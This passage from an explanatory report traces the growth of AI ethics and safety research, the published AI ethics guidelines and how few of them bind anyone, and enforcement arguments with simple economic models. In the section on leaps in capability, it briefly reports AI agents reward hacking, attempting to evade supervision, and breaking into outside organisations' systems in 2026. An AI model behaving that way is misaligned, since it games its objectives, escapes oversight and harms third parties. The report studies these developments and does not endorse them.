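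FAccT published the paper in March 2021 and suspended Google as a sponsor. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* pointed out that the conference kept DeepMind, which Google's parent company also owned, as a sponsor. A year later, FAccT's steering committee voted to reject money from Google and Meta, but the conference took $75,000 from DeepMind.

We can't tell from one case how often companies block research, and we rarely hear about researchers who quietly give in. There is some evidence of a wider practice at Google. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research and to consult the policy and public relations teams on certain subjects.

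#### What companies study now

Companies' research has since moved towards safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities between 2020 and early 2025. The universities wrote about twice as many as the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for theirs than any of the universities did. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, and largely left research on ethics and bias to academics.

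Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. Strauss and colleagues suspect commercial motives, since research on how products affect their users could hurt sales or help someone suing the company. But university researchers, who do not sell chatbots, devoted only 6 per cent of their papers to these topics. Part of the explanation may be that outsiders cannot study how people use the systems because companies keep the records to themselves.

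### Government demand

Governments were slow to ask for research on the early cases. As attorney general, Eric Holder asked the US Sentencing Commission to study possible bias in risk scores. The commission was not studying this when ProPublica began its analysis, so the reporters did the work themselves.

By 2018 official bodies in Europe wanted advice. The Council of Europe's anti-discrimination department commissioned the study by Zuiderveen Borgesius, and the European Commission set up the expert group that wrote its 2019 ethics guidelines. Zuiderveen Borgesius based his study on existing literature, relied heavily on a 2016 article about how AI can discriminate by accident, and concluded that more research was needed. At this stage governments were drawing on an existing field, though they gave its members an audience and a reason to continue.

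Public money has supported some of this research. The US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with Amazon, and governments provide most of the funding for the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. FAccT had no government sponsors in 2022, but governments usually fund research through grants and university salaries rather than by sponsoring conferences.

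Governments acted later and more directly on safety. Britain created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, employs scientists to test advanced models, so the government now does safety research itself. Both institutes appeared a year after ChatGPT, and neither government would probably have set one up so quickly without it. The institutes therefore probably helped sustain the growth in safety research rather than start it.

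### Leaps in capability

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The narrow count of safety papers roughly doubled in 2023 and more than tripled in 2024. If the release drew researchers to the field, the rise would be smaller at first and then steeper, because studies take months to do and conferences take months to review them. The falling share of papers with connections to established safety groups also fits this explanation, because it suggests that many of the new authors came from elsewhere in AI.

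ChatGPT and its successors gave these researchers capable systems to study. Before 2022, researchers interested in deception by AI systems mostly had to reason about hypothetical machines or build toy examples. Afterwards they could question a capable model for a few dollars and count how often it misled them. The systems of 2025 and 2026 can also carry out long tasks as agents, so researchers can directly observe reward hacking and attempts to evade supervision. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, came too late to affect that year's paper count, because the two conferences it covers had already made their selections.

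OpenAI's vocabulary changed at the same time. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on the company's website from December 2015 to July 2025. "Safe" and related words appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024. "Risk" rose from 45 to 386 over the same period. Words related to "ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year. These are raw totals, so some of the increase may be because OpenAI published more, but that wouldn't explain why "ethics" stayed rare. ChatGPT seems to have increased the company's interest in safety, or at least in talking about it, which makes it hard to separate company demand from AI capability as causes of the field's growth after 2022.

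### Different causes for ethics and safety

Documented harms are the explanation that best fits the growth of ethics research. The famous cases came just before or during that growth, and researchers went on to study the same subjects. Company money and government commissions help explain how so many people could afford to do this work, and company money may also have influenced which approaches flourished. ChatGPT arrived when the field was already well established, but it probably contributed too, since the number of AI ethics papers grew particularly fast between 2023 and 2024.

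Safety research appears to have grown in two stages. Before 2022, arguments about future AI and money from a few donors produced a small group of specialists. The leap in capability then drew in many more researchers, some of whom were hired by companies and governments. COMPAS and *Gender Shades* explain very little of this growth, because neither concerned the loss of control over a powerful system. The two stages may also have depended on each other. The earlier specialists gave the researchers who arrived after ChatGPT a list of problems to start from and most of their supervisors, but might still be writing a few dozen papers a year if ChatGPT had not been released.

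### How conferences made careers

New conferences helped the field grow by making it easier to build a career in it. In computer science, hiring and promotion depend heavily on papers at peer-reviewed conferences. Before 2018, someone who wanted to study discriminatory software usually had to persuade reviewers who were mainly interested in making software more accurate. That year, FAccT (then called FAT*) and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, both met for the first time. Their reviewers thought such work worth publishing, which gave young researchers papers they could list on their CVs.

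By 2021, Laufer and colleagues could find 918 people who had written or reviewed papers for FAccT or helped organise the conference. FAccT also pays for some people to attend, and its 2022 accounts include $190,000 for travel and accessibility grants. Companies look for recruits there, and Barocas and Hildebrandt list sponsors' hiring advantage among the risks of taking their money. Gebru, for example, published *Gender Shades* at the first meeting while working for Microsoft, then led a team at Google and later founded an independent institute.

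Universities built their own institutes. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in university AI networks for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*. One, describing the pull of industry money, said, "Every university now has an AI institute and an AI ethics institute."

A separate conference also has drawbacks. Some respondents in Laufer and colleagues' study feared that FAccT would isolate researchers who care about social values from the rest of computer science, and that belonging to it might be risky for junior staff. Safety researchers have relied more on general AI conferences, where their papers appear beside work on making models more powerful. This may have made it easier for other AI researchers to join them after 2022.

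AI safety and ethics researchers now share a conference, held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). At its second meeting, in 2026, Roytburg and Miller presented evidence that the two groups seldom work together, and proposed shared research programmes and venues as a remedy.

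## What the published guidelines say, and how few of them bind anyone

Companies, ministries and campaign groups were publishing principles while researchers were founding conferences. In the Berkman Klein Center interview *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalls that in early 2018 she seemed to hear about a new set of principles "every other day". She noticed the same vocabulary recurring but couldn't tell how similar the documents were. Several research teams, including hers, set out to collect and systematically compare them.

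### How researchers compared the documents

No library catalogues AI guidelines, so each team had to find them first. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 27 on four websites that already listed such documents. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and checked the first 200 results for each, which added 28. References in those documents led to another 17. The team monitored new publications until 23 April 2019 and found 12 more, for a total of 84.

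A document qualified if an institution had issued it, its title or description referred to AI or something closely related, and it took a moral position on what people should do. It also had to be in English, French, German, Italian or Greek. One researcher then read all 84 documents and attached a label, or code, to every relevant passage. Of the 3,457 codes, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted these into eleven groups. For example, they put passages about "disclosure" and "interpretability" under transparency.

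Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, aimed to cover only guidelines that had mattered in international debate. He left out documents more than five years old, most documents about a single country, and most company policies, though he kept the principles of Google, Microsoft and a few others because the press had made them famous. His sample has 22 documents (the 2019 preprint had 21, a number some later papers still repeat). Four of the 22 are annual reports by one research group, the AI Now Institute, and two are successive versions of the same text from the engineers' association IEEE.

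Fjeld and her colleagues chose 36 prominent documents, few enough to show side by side in one diagram. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) covers 200 documents from 37 countries. The team merged an inventory of 167 documents kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation, with another list of 90, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. Ten researchers each read a share, and one member of the team then went through all 200 to classify them consistently.

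| Survey | Documents | Period | Main issuers | Most frequent principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | To April 2019; 88% after 2016 | Companies 19, governments 18, research institutions 9 | Transparency 87%, justice and fairness 81%, avoiding harm 71%, responsibility 71%, privacy 56% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Up to five years old when selected | Research bodies 9, industry 8, governments 3 | Privacy 82%, fairness 82%, accountability 77%, transparency 73%, safety 73%, common good 73% |
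| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Survey published 2020 | Governments 13, companies 8 | Fairness 100%, privacy 97%, accountability 97%, transparency 94%, safety 81% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 64.5% from 2017–2019 | Governments 24%, companies 24% | Transparency (most frequent), reliability and safety 78%, fairness, privacy, accountability |
| AlgorithmWatch inventory | 167 | None before 2013 | – | A source list, with no count of principles |

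Fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency rank near the top in all four surveys, with safety close behind. Transparency appeared in 87 per cent of the documents in both the original review of 84 and Ienca and Vayena's later review of 116.

The surveys found the same principles partly because they drew on some of the same documents. The Asilomar principles, Google's principles and an IBM guide appear in both Hagendorff's sample and that of Jobin and colleagues. Hagendorff also used the AlgorithmWatch inventory to check for gaps, and Corrêa and colleagues used it as a starting point.

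Some of the agreement also comes from how the researchers grouped the passages. Jobin and colleagues' category of justice and fairness includes bias, diversity, accessibility, the right to challenge a decision, and the distribution of AI's benefits. A company that promised unbiased training data and a trade union that wanted the profits from AI shared would both count as supporters of justice. Corrêa and colleagues put personal autonomy in the same category as "technological sovereignty", a country's ability to do without foreign technology. Hagendorff, by contrast, separated explainability from transparency, which is probably one reason his figure for transparency is lower.

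Hand coding also depends on what the reader counts as discussing a subject. Hagendorff writes that the guidelines do not discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but his sample includes the Asilomar principles, which cover self-improving machines. Corrêa and colleagues complain that guidelines pay little attention to long-term effects, because only about 2 per cent of the documents deal mainly with them. But they put 52 per cent in a category for documents covering both short-term and long-term problems. That category is broad and includes job losses and environmental damage as well as human extinction, so neither figure is a good measure of how seriously guideline writers took catastrophic risk.

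### Why some subjects are popular

Hagendorff thinks the most popular principles are the ones engineers already have tools for. Programmers can measure differences in error rates between groups, and can add mathematical noise to data so that nobody can identify the people in it. Software that protects workers or preserves democratic control is much harder to write. Corrêa and colleagues similarly suggest that transparency became the leading concern in 2018 because researchers already had techniques for explaining models, and that people may prefer to show concern about problems they know how to start solving.

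This is plausible, but the counts aren't enough to confirm it. Many of the countries that produced guidelines already had laws on privacy and discrimination, and companies may have mentioned those subjects for that reason.

Some subjects receive little attention in the guidelines. Only two of Hagendorff's 22 guidelines discussed the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and the labour of people who label data, and only three discussed protection for whistleblowers. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in 14 of 84 documents and solidarity in six. *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, De los Ríos and Walters, 2022) reviewed 47 guidelines and found that relatively few focused on how businesses make decisions about AI, as opposed to how algorithms make decisions. Ethics washing was among the guidelines' most common criticisms of business practices, according to a summary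 published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

### Agreement on words and disagreement on content

Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions of transparency. In its ARCC framework, the Chinese technology company Tencent calls for "algorithmic audit", explanations of AI decisions "when appropriate", and protection of "individuals' right to know". The accounting firm PwC writes in its guide to responsible AI that people "must be enabled to look under the hood". PwC wants developers to expose the reasoning behind each decision and adapt their explanations to the audience, since regulators and consumers need different things.

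An insurer that uses AI to price car insurance might send each customer a clear, personal explanation of the price but refuse to let auditors examine the system. It would largely meet PwC's definition of transparency but fail Tencent's. A competitor might let auditors examine its system and publish a description of the system's purpose and limits, but decide that individual explanations are not "appropriate" for routine pricing. It could claim to meet Tencent's definition, but not PwC's. A survey would record both PwC and Tencent as supporting transparency.

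The definitions of fairness differ at least as much. The Internet Society, a non-profit, relates fairness to AI that provides social and economic opportunities for all. *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa*, a set of principles from New Zealand, requires that AI systems "do not unjustly harm" people. A tutoring program might work equally well for every child but be so expensive that only rich schools buy it. It would probably satisfy the New Zealand wording, since it does not make anyone's education worse, but it would not provide opportunities for all. To meet the Internet Society's definition, someone would have to make the program cheaper or pay for poor schools to have it.

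The guidelines disagree even about who is accountable. Most of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues read assign responsibility to developers, some include users, and a few extend it to the algorithms themselves. Jobin and colleagues also found disagreement over whether machines can be accountable or only people can.

The principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example of bias and privacy. A hospital whose skin-cancer program performs badly on dark skin may need many more photographs of dark-skinned patients. But respecting privacy means letting those patients refuse, and if many do, the program will stay biased. Jobin and colleagues found the guidelines unclear about which principle should take priority and who should decide. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt has argued that the shared principles conceal deep moral and political disagreements, and these cases support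 him. Still, the shared vocabulary has some value, because a government that endorses "transparency" has at least accepted that secrecy about AI needs a justification, and critics can hold it to that.

### When the documents appeared, and who is missing

Of Corrêa and colleagues' 200 documents, 129 (64.5 per cent) date from 2017 to 2019, and 61 (30.5 per cent) from 2018 alone. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that scandals contributed to this boom. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. The timing fits, though the boom began in 2017. The apparent decline after 2019 is less certain, because AlgorithmWatch launched its inventory in April 2019 and compilers may update such lists less thoroughly after launch.

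Governments and companies each produced 24 per cent of the documents. Civil society groups produced 17 per cent, other non-profit organisations 16 per cent and academic institutions 12.5 per cent. Companies most often endorsed reliability, which appeared in 87.5 per cent of their documents, while governments most often endorsed transparency (89.5 per cent) and civil society groups fairness (88.2 per cent).

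The geography is far more lopsided. The United States produced 58 of the documents, Britain 24 and Germany 20, while all of Latin America produced seven and India one. Jobin and colleagues found no document from an individual African or South American country. The AlgorithmWatch inventory listed none from Latin America and only two from southern Africa and southern Asia.

The choice of search languages explains part of this. Corrêa and colleagues searched in English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, and Hagendorff searched only in English. China published about 102,000 AI papers in 2019, compared with 74,000 from the United States, but only 11 of the 200 documents in the sample are from China. A team that could read Chinese would almost certainly have found more.

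The surveys can also miss countries that regulate AI without publishing AI principles. Corrêa and colleagues cite research showing that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had privacy and data protection laws. These laws can apply to AI systems that use personal data and, unlike most guidelines, are binding, but a search for "AI principles" will not find them.

For well-represented countries, the surveys contain little information about who wrote the documents. About two-thirds of the documents list no authors. Where names were available, software that guesses gender from first names classified 34 per cent as female.

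These gaps matter because a principle may affect people who had no part in writing it. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* argues that broad principles written without consulting the people affected can leave users with burdens that developers should carry. For example, a developer can comply with a call for openness by publishing forty pages of documentation, which leaves each user to work out how the system will affect them.

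### How few documents propose binding rules

Corrêa and colleagues found soft law in 196 of their documents (98 per cent) and proposals for binding rules in nine (4.5 per cent). The percentages add up to more than 100 because one document could contain both. If every document fell into at least one category, 191 contained only soft law, five contained both, and four proposed only binding rules.

Governments, unlike companies and charities, can make laws, but only nine of the 48 documents they issued (18.7 per cent) proposed binding rules. Canada, Germany and Britain accounted for six of the nine. A proposal binds nobody until a legislature or regulator adopts it, so the number of documents with legal force may be lower still.

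The figure of 98 per cent is the voluntary share of the guidelines surveyed, not of all rules about AI. Corrêa and colleagues started from two collections of guidelines and principles, then searched for more with terms such as "Artificial Intelligence Guidelines" and "Code of Conduct", which legislators rarely use to name statutes. The same paper cites a count of AI-related bills passed into law, which rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. The survey does show that when governments published guidance on AI ethics in these years, they seldom attached legal duties to it.

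Most of the documents also give developers little practical help. Corrêa and colleagues classified 96 per cent as normative, meaning they set out what people should or shouldn't do. Only 2 per cent offered practical tools, such as software for reducing bias or a questionnaire for assessing one's own system. Hagendorff found technical explanations in only two of the 22 guidelines he reviewed, and described those as sparse. The 22 ranged from 75 words for Microsoft's principles to more than 108,000 for the later IEEE text, and a survey that counts documents gives the two equal weight.

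The guidelines contain more usable advice than these percentages suggest, but it has to be extracted. Ryan and Stahl (2021), in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, compiled the specific recommendations behind the shared principles into a single practical guide. But a developer faces no greater penalty for ignoring their guide than for ignoring the originals.

A document without legal force can still bind people. Jobin and colleagues found that 24 of the 84 guidelines were addressed to the issuer's own members, staff or others within its sphere of activity, and an employer can discipline staff who break its rules. *Policies in Parallel?* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2025) compared one such group of documents, the AI policies of 52 news organisations. An editor who forbids reporters to publish AI-generated text without checking it can monitor compliance and dismiss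 anyone who breaks the rule. But nobody outside the newsroom can make the editor enforce the policy or stop the publisher from abandoning it. Many company principles have the same weakness and restrain junior employees more than the executives who wrote them.

The surveys cannot show how often guidelines change what organisations do, because they record only what organisations published. Two insurers could adopt identical principles, and a researcher coding the documents would code both the same way even if one redesigned its pricing system and the other changed nothing. Hagendorff asks whether guidelines affect decisions in AI development and answers, "No, most often not." He may be right, but he describes his approach to the question as theoretical, and his count of 22 documents does not answer it. More companies now endorse safety, but that does not show that they have become more careful.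 To find out whether people obeyed a guideline, a researcher has to observe them, interview them or test what they built.

### Inventories and guidelines since 2024

Later collections are often smaller than the 200 documents gathered by Corrêa and colleagues, but more useful for certain purposes. *AI Ethics Guidelines Documents* (Griffin and colleagues, 2024) contains 87 operational guidelines from governments, companies, non-profit organisations, associations and coalitions. It includes the original files rather than just web addresses. Organisations can rewrite or delete a web page without telling anyone, and Jobin and colleagues already had to cite one document from a web archive. With the files, other researchers can repeat the coding and check whether an organisation has since weakened its promises.

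Researchers have also begun to record more than which principles a document contains. The coding form in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) separates legally binding texts, non-binding guidance, voluntary frameworks and mixtures of these. It also records whether a document defines its principles clearly and provides concrete ways to carry them out. These details help show whether a document meets at least one requirement for enforcement, a duty specific enough for violations to be identified.

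Other research still relies heavily on the early documents. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of nine earlier reviews, gives the EU's ethics guidelines, the Montreal Declaration and the Beijing AI Principles as its examples of prominent frameworks. All three had been published by 2019, before ChatGPT was released.

Yet governments have kept issuing guidance, including in countries that barely featured in the early surveys. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists India's national guidelines from November 2025, South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector from January 2026, and Japan's guideline on buying generative AI from June 2026. It also notes whether an instrument is binding, and marks the United Arab Emirates' AI ethics principles, for example, as non-binding. The newer titles suggest a move towards narrower subjects,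 which makes the guidance more useful to a bank or a purchasing officer than a general declaration would be.

*AI Through Ethical Lenses* compares guidelines for AI in healthcare with the rules for making medicines, which set minimum standards that manufacturers must meet. The AI guidelines instead switch between technical and ethical expectations, which makes it harder for a hospital or developer to know what counts as compliance.

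Some European guidelines are now more closely tied to law. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examines 37 British and EU documents relevant to AI in public services. Some give ordinary advice, such as a good practice guide from Britain's National Audit Office, but they also include the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) and on transparency obligations (2026). Unlike the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, the 2026 guidelines explain a legal duty that already exists in the EU's AI Act. Both are soft law, and a survey could reasonably put them in the same category, but a company that disregards the 2026 guidelines may be breaking the law.

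## The argument that principles cannot govern without enforcement

The best-known critics of AI principles argued from the nature of the documents and of the companies that sign them, without data on whether anyone follows the principles. They tend to conflate three claims: that the principles are too vague to follow, that nobody enforces them, and that they do harm by delaying laws.

Principles could be vague, go unenforced or delay legislation, and any of these could be true without the others. "Publish the error rate for each age group by 1 March" is precise, but a company can ignore it if nobody checks. The EU's right to "meaningful information" about automated decisions is vague but enforceable. A vague principle that nobody enforces will not delay legislation if legislators take no notice of it. The remedies also differ, because better drafting would make a principle less vague but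 would not get it enforced. If principles do delay legislation, better drafting might even lengthen the delay, because a more convincing document would give legislators a better excuse to wait.

### The comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) makes the most careful version of the argument, by comparing AI with medicine. AI guidelines had converged on principles similar to the four commonly used in medical ethics: respecting patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The EU's expert group, for example, proposed respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Principles have influenced medicine, but Mittelstadt doubts they will work for AI, because he thinks AI development lacks four things that medicine has: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods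 of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of keeping the patient healthy. Doctors also have *fiduciary duties*, legal obligations to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. A company that builds a program for pricing insurance owes its main duties to its shareholders, and the people whose premiums rise are not its customers. Balancing interests in AI development therefore becomes a contest between the parties, while in medicine it is more of a joint effort.

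Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals have budgets too, and that private companies develop many treatments. He answers that strict regulation prevents them from sacrificing patients to profit. This is a good answer, but it changes the argument, because if regulation protects patients from profit-seeking companies, common aims may not be essential.

AI in medicine is a test of this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and related technology, including the regulation of AI medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturers are ordinary companies, but the FDA reviews their evidence before a device goes on sale and can recall the device or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates this system "strong" on accountability. It is weaker once a device is on the market, because the FDA then relies heavily on manufacturers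 to report problems. Still, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025, and it seems to have managed to regulate them without relying on the kind of bond that doctors have with their patients.

The second difference Mittelstadt identifies is in the fields' histories. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, whereas the current one gives detailed guidance on many practices and technologies. Scandals drove much of the change. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated, led to the National Research Act of 1974 and then to the Belmont Report on research ethics. The main professional associations in computing, the ACM and the IEEE, also have codes, but Mittelstadt finds these codes short and theoretical by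 comparison.

This history supports his conclusion better than it supports his premise. The Tuskegee study continued until 1972, 25 years after the Nuremberg Code, so a long tradition and an explicit code did not stop it. Congress responded with a statute. AI's lack of history may also matter less as the field ages. A more lasting difference is that a surgeon usually sees the result of a mistake, while a developer may never learn that a program has harmed someone. If nobody discovers the harm, the profession can't learn from it. Even if the harm is discovered, it may be impossible to trace it to one person's decision.

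The third difference is that medicine has hospital ethics committees, licensing boards and past cases to turn its principles into decisions, and doctors rarely need to cite the principles themselves. In AI, each developer has to do most of this work alone. For example, suppose everyone agrees that a hiring program should be fair. The team building it decides that this means rejecting equal shares of qualified men and qualified women, that "qualified" means likely to get a good rating after a year in the job, and that a gap of two percentage points is acceptable. People who believe in fairness could object to any of these decisions. As Mittelstadt points out, agreement on a principle doesn't justify the detailed requirements that someone derives from it.

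Some practical methods already existed when Hagendorff was writing. He praised a proposal by Timnit Gebru and others for "datasheets", standard forms that record where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for, but he called such work an exception. Developers can also publish "model cards", which report how well a model works for different groups of people. Both tools make it easier to see what a developer has done, but they don't establish whether a gap of two percentage points in performance between groups is acceptable.

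The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued and can lose the licence to practise. The ACM can expel a software engineer, but in most countries engineers need no licence, so an expelled member can keep working. Mittelstadt mentioned data protection law as an exception, and thought stronger mechanisms unlikely in the near term. The EU adopted a general law on AI in 2024, so he was too pessimistic. But the law supports his main point, because the EU's legislators evidently did not think that principles were enough.

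Accountability therefore matters most in the comparison. The FDA can hold companies to account even though they have no special bond with patients, while having patients and a professional tradition did not stop the doctors at Tuskegee from doing harm. Mittelstadt concludes only that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI, a more modest claim than some later critics make. He does not object to writing principles, but he also suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police, and he wants AI ethics to examine companies and their business models as well as the conduct of individual engineers.

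### Whether principles are too vague to follow

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further than Mittelstadt and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Sustainability is one of his examples of a meaningless principle. An EU advisory group wanted AI to protect the basic conditions for life on Earth, but the oil and gas industry also promotes AI in the name of sustainability. Munn argues that companies can define such words to suit products they have already designed, then tick a box to say they have complied.

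Björn Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, accuses Munn of cherry-picking. Lundgren most often cites a set of guidelines that contains more than 70 requirements, grouped under seven principles and linked to particular stages of development. He is one of the four people who wrote it, so he is hardly neutral, but it shows that guidelines can be much more specific than Munn suggests.

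Lundgren also thinks some vagueness is useful. The dispute over COMPAS showed that a program often can't satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once, so a principle that imposed one measure everywhere would be wrong in some settings. He would rather leave the principle open and have the guideline require developers to choose a measure, apply it and tell people which one they chose.

One of Lundgren's own examples is a requirement that developers "appropriately" balance a system's performance against how well people can understand its decisions. It adds that accuracy may matter more in healthcare, and explanations more in policing. Lundgren believes that a reasonable person could tell whether a developer had met requirements like these. But suppose a police force can choose between a program that is right 90 per cent of the time and gives no reasons, and one that is right 80 per cent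 of the time and explains every result. It chooses the first, and says the balance is appropriate because wrong results lead to wrongful arrests. Local residents disagree. The two sides can argue over a definite requirement, but the guideline doesn't appoint anyone to decide who is right.

Many principles are too vague to follow, but careful drafting can remove much of the vagueness, and an adjudicator can deal with the rest. The lack of an adjudicator is a problem of enforcement, and the critics have a stronger case about enforcement than about vagueness.

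### Why a company might ignore a principle it accepts

Hagendorff argues that ethics has no means of enforcing its own claims. People who behave badly may lose their reputation or their membership of a professional body, but he considers these weak threats. He quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared modern ethics to "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". Ethics is weak, he argues, because businesses make decisions mainly in economic terms, so an ethical objection counts only when it affects their finances. He acknowledges exceptions, such as Google's withdrawal from the US military project Maven after its staff protested. Even then, he notes, the company may have been worried about the cost of a damaged reputation.

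The complaint that AI ethics is "toothless" has two meanings. For Munn, it means that nothing happens to those who break the rules. His example is a council of outside experts that Google announced in 2019, which was to review the company's AI projects but had no power to veto them. Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020), in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, agree that using ethics as a substitute for law invites abuse. But they argue that ethics has powerful teeth of its own, and that AI ethics barely uses them because it is stuck on principles. Commenting on their article, the philosopher Pär Segerdahl writes of an ethics that renews "our ability to see the new". Ethics of this kind might notice a harm that no rule covers yet and that an inspector with a checklist would probably miss, but it could not make a company do anything about it.

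#### The cost of complying

Mittelstadt observes that signing a code without clear, enforceable obligations costs developers nothing and can improve their reputation immediately. Keeping to the code is another matter. A company that cares only about money will comply when

*c* ≤ *b* + *pF*

where *c* is the cost of complying, *b* is the reputational gain from complying (in money), *p* is the chance of a sanction for not complying, and *F* is the size of that sanction.

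Suppose a company sells hiring software and has published a principle of fairness. Testing each version for bias and correcting any faults would cost €500,000 a year. Some employers prefer software with a good record, so compliance would bring in an extra €200,000 a year. With no regulator, *p* is zero, and the company would lose €300,000 a year by following its own principle.

If the government introduces a fine of €2 million and inspectors catch one offender in ten, the expected fine is €200,000. This raises the right-hand side to €400,000, still less than the cost of complying. If inspectors catch one in five, the right-hand side rises to €600,000 and the company complies.

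Inspections can also increase *b*. Employers will pay more for fair software only if they can distinguish it from software whose maker only claims it is fair. If they can't, *b* falls to about zero, and a one-in-five chance of the fine is no longer enough (€400,000 against €500,000). A public register of test results might therefore improve compliance even if the fine stayed the same.

The inequality also allows for principles that work without any penalty. If the tests cost only €100,000, the company would run them to gain the €200,000 in extra sales. Publishing the principle can help, because customers then know what to ask for. So the argument that principles need enforcement applies mainly to those that are expensive to follow and whose breach outsiders can't easily see.

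Managers and engineers at real companies have consciences, and a company that upsets its staff may find it harder to recruit. These factors can be counted as part of *b*, but someone who keeps adjusting *b* until it fits what a company did is no longer making a prediction.

#### Two developers in competition

Competition can make companies break a promise that they would all prefer to keep. Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to spend several months testing new models before release. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

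| | B complies | B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not comply** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies test, both have safer products and neither falls behind, so each gets 3. If only A tests, B releases its model first and takes most of the customers, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. If neither tests, each gets 1.

A is better off skipping the tests whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. The same is true for B, so both skip the tests and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint declaration of principles changes nothing, because the payoffs in the table stay the same.

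Suppose a regulator now takes 2 from any developer that does not comply.

| | B complies | B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A does not comply** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If B complies, A now gets 3 by complying and 2 by not complying. If B does not comply, A gets 0 by complying and −1 by not complying. Complying is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both developers run the tests, get 3 and avoid the penalty. Any certain penalty above 1 would have the same effect, because each developer gains only 1 by skipping the tests. But if the regulator caught only four offenders in ten, a penalty of 2 would average 0.8, too little to deter them.

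The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If A is in a country with the law and B is not, A complies and gets 0 while B skips the tests and gets 4. A is then worse off than when neither country had a law. This is a serious argument against regulating in one country alone, though it also supports international rules. Anthropic has used similar reasoning about its competitors to explain changes to its safety policy.

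The strongest objection to the game is that real developers meet more than once. Suppose each company complies as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other breaches. A company that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If *d* is the weight it gives to each round relative to the one before, complying is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3. Two reasonably patient companies could therefore keep their promises without a regulator, and a clear guideline would help them by defining a breach.

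But each company has to be able to see whether the other is cheating, which is difficult when tests are private. Cooperation is also harder if there are many developers, or if they expect the first to build a very powerful system to win outright, since there would then be no later rounds to worry about. Hagendorff thinks that simply talking about an AI race makes precautions less likely. In the game, too, a company that believes it is racing for a final prize will act as if it is, even if it is wrong.

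#### Enforcement from elsewhere

Lundgren agrees that guidelines alone are toothless, but he does not think this is a fault in the guidelines, since enforcement has to come from somewhere else. His example is the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products sold in the EU to declare that they meet European standards. Manufacturers often certify their own products, so he takes the mark as evidence that enforcement can rely partly on companies' good conduct. He also suggests that a company could make a legally binding statement that it follows certain guidelines, which would make it liable if it did not.

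Both suggestions are sensible, but both depend on law. A manufacturer that puts a CE mark on an unsafe toaster breaks the law, and the authorities can order the toaster off the market. A binding announcement works only if a court will enforce it. Lundgren has therefore defended guidelines as one part of a system that also has inspectors and penalties, and Mittelstadt could accept most of that.

Rost examined what happens without the rest of the system. He assessed the promises that AI companies made to the White House and in Seoul, together with their own safety policies, against six standards that political theorists set for legitimate authority. In his judgement the commitments fail four of them:

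- **Legitimacy:** the companies decide which risks matter, choose the tests and interpret the results, with no democratic authorisation.
- **Accountability:** no outside body can demand an explanation or impose consequences.
- **Non-domination:** the people affected have no effective way to challenge a company's decisions.
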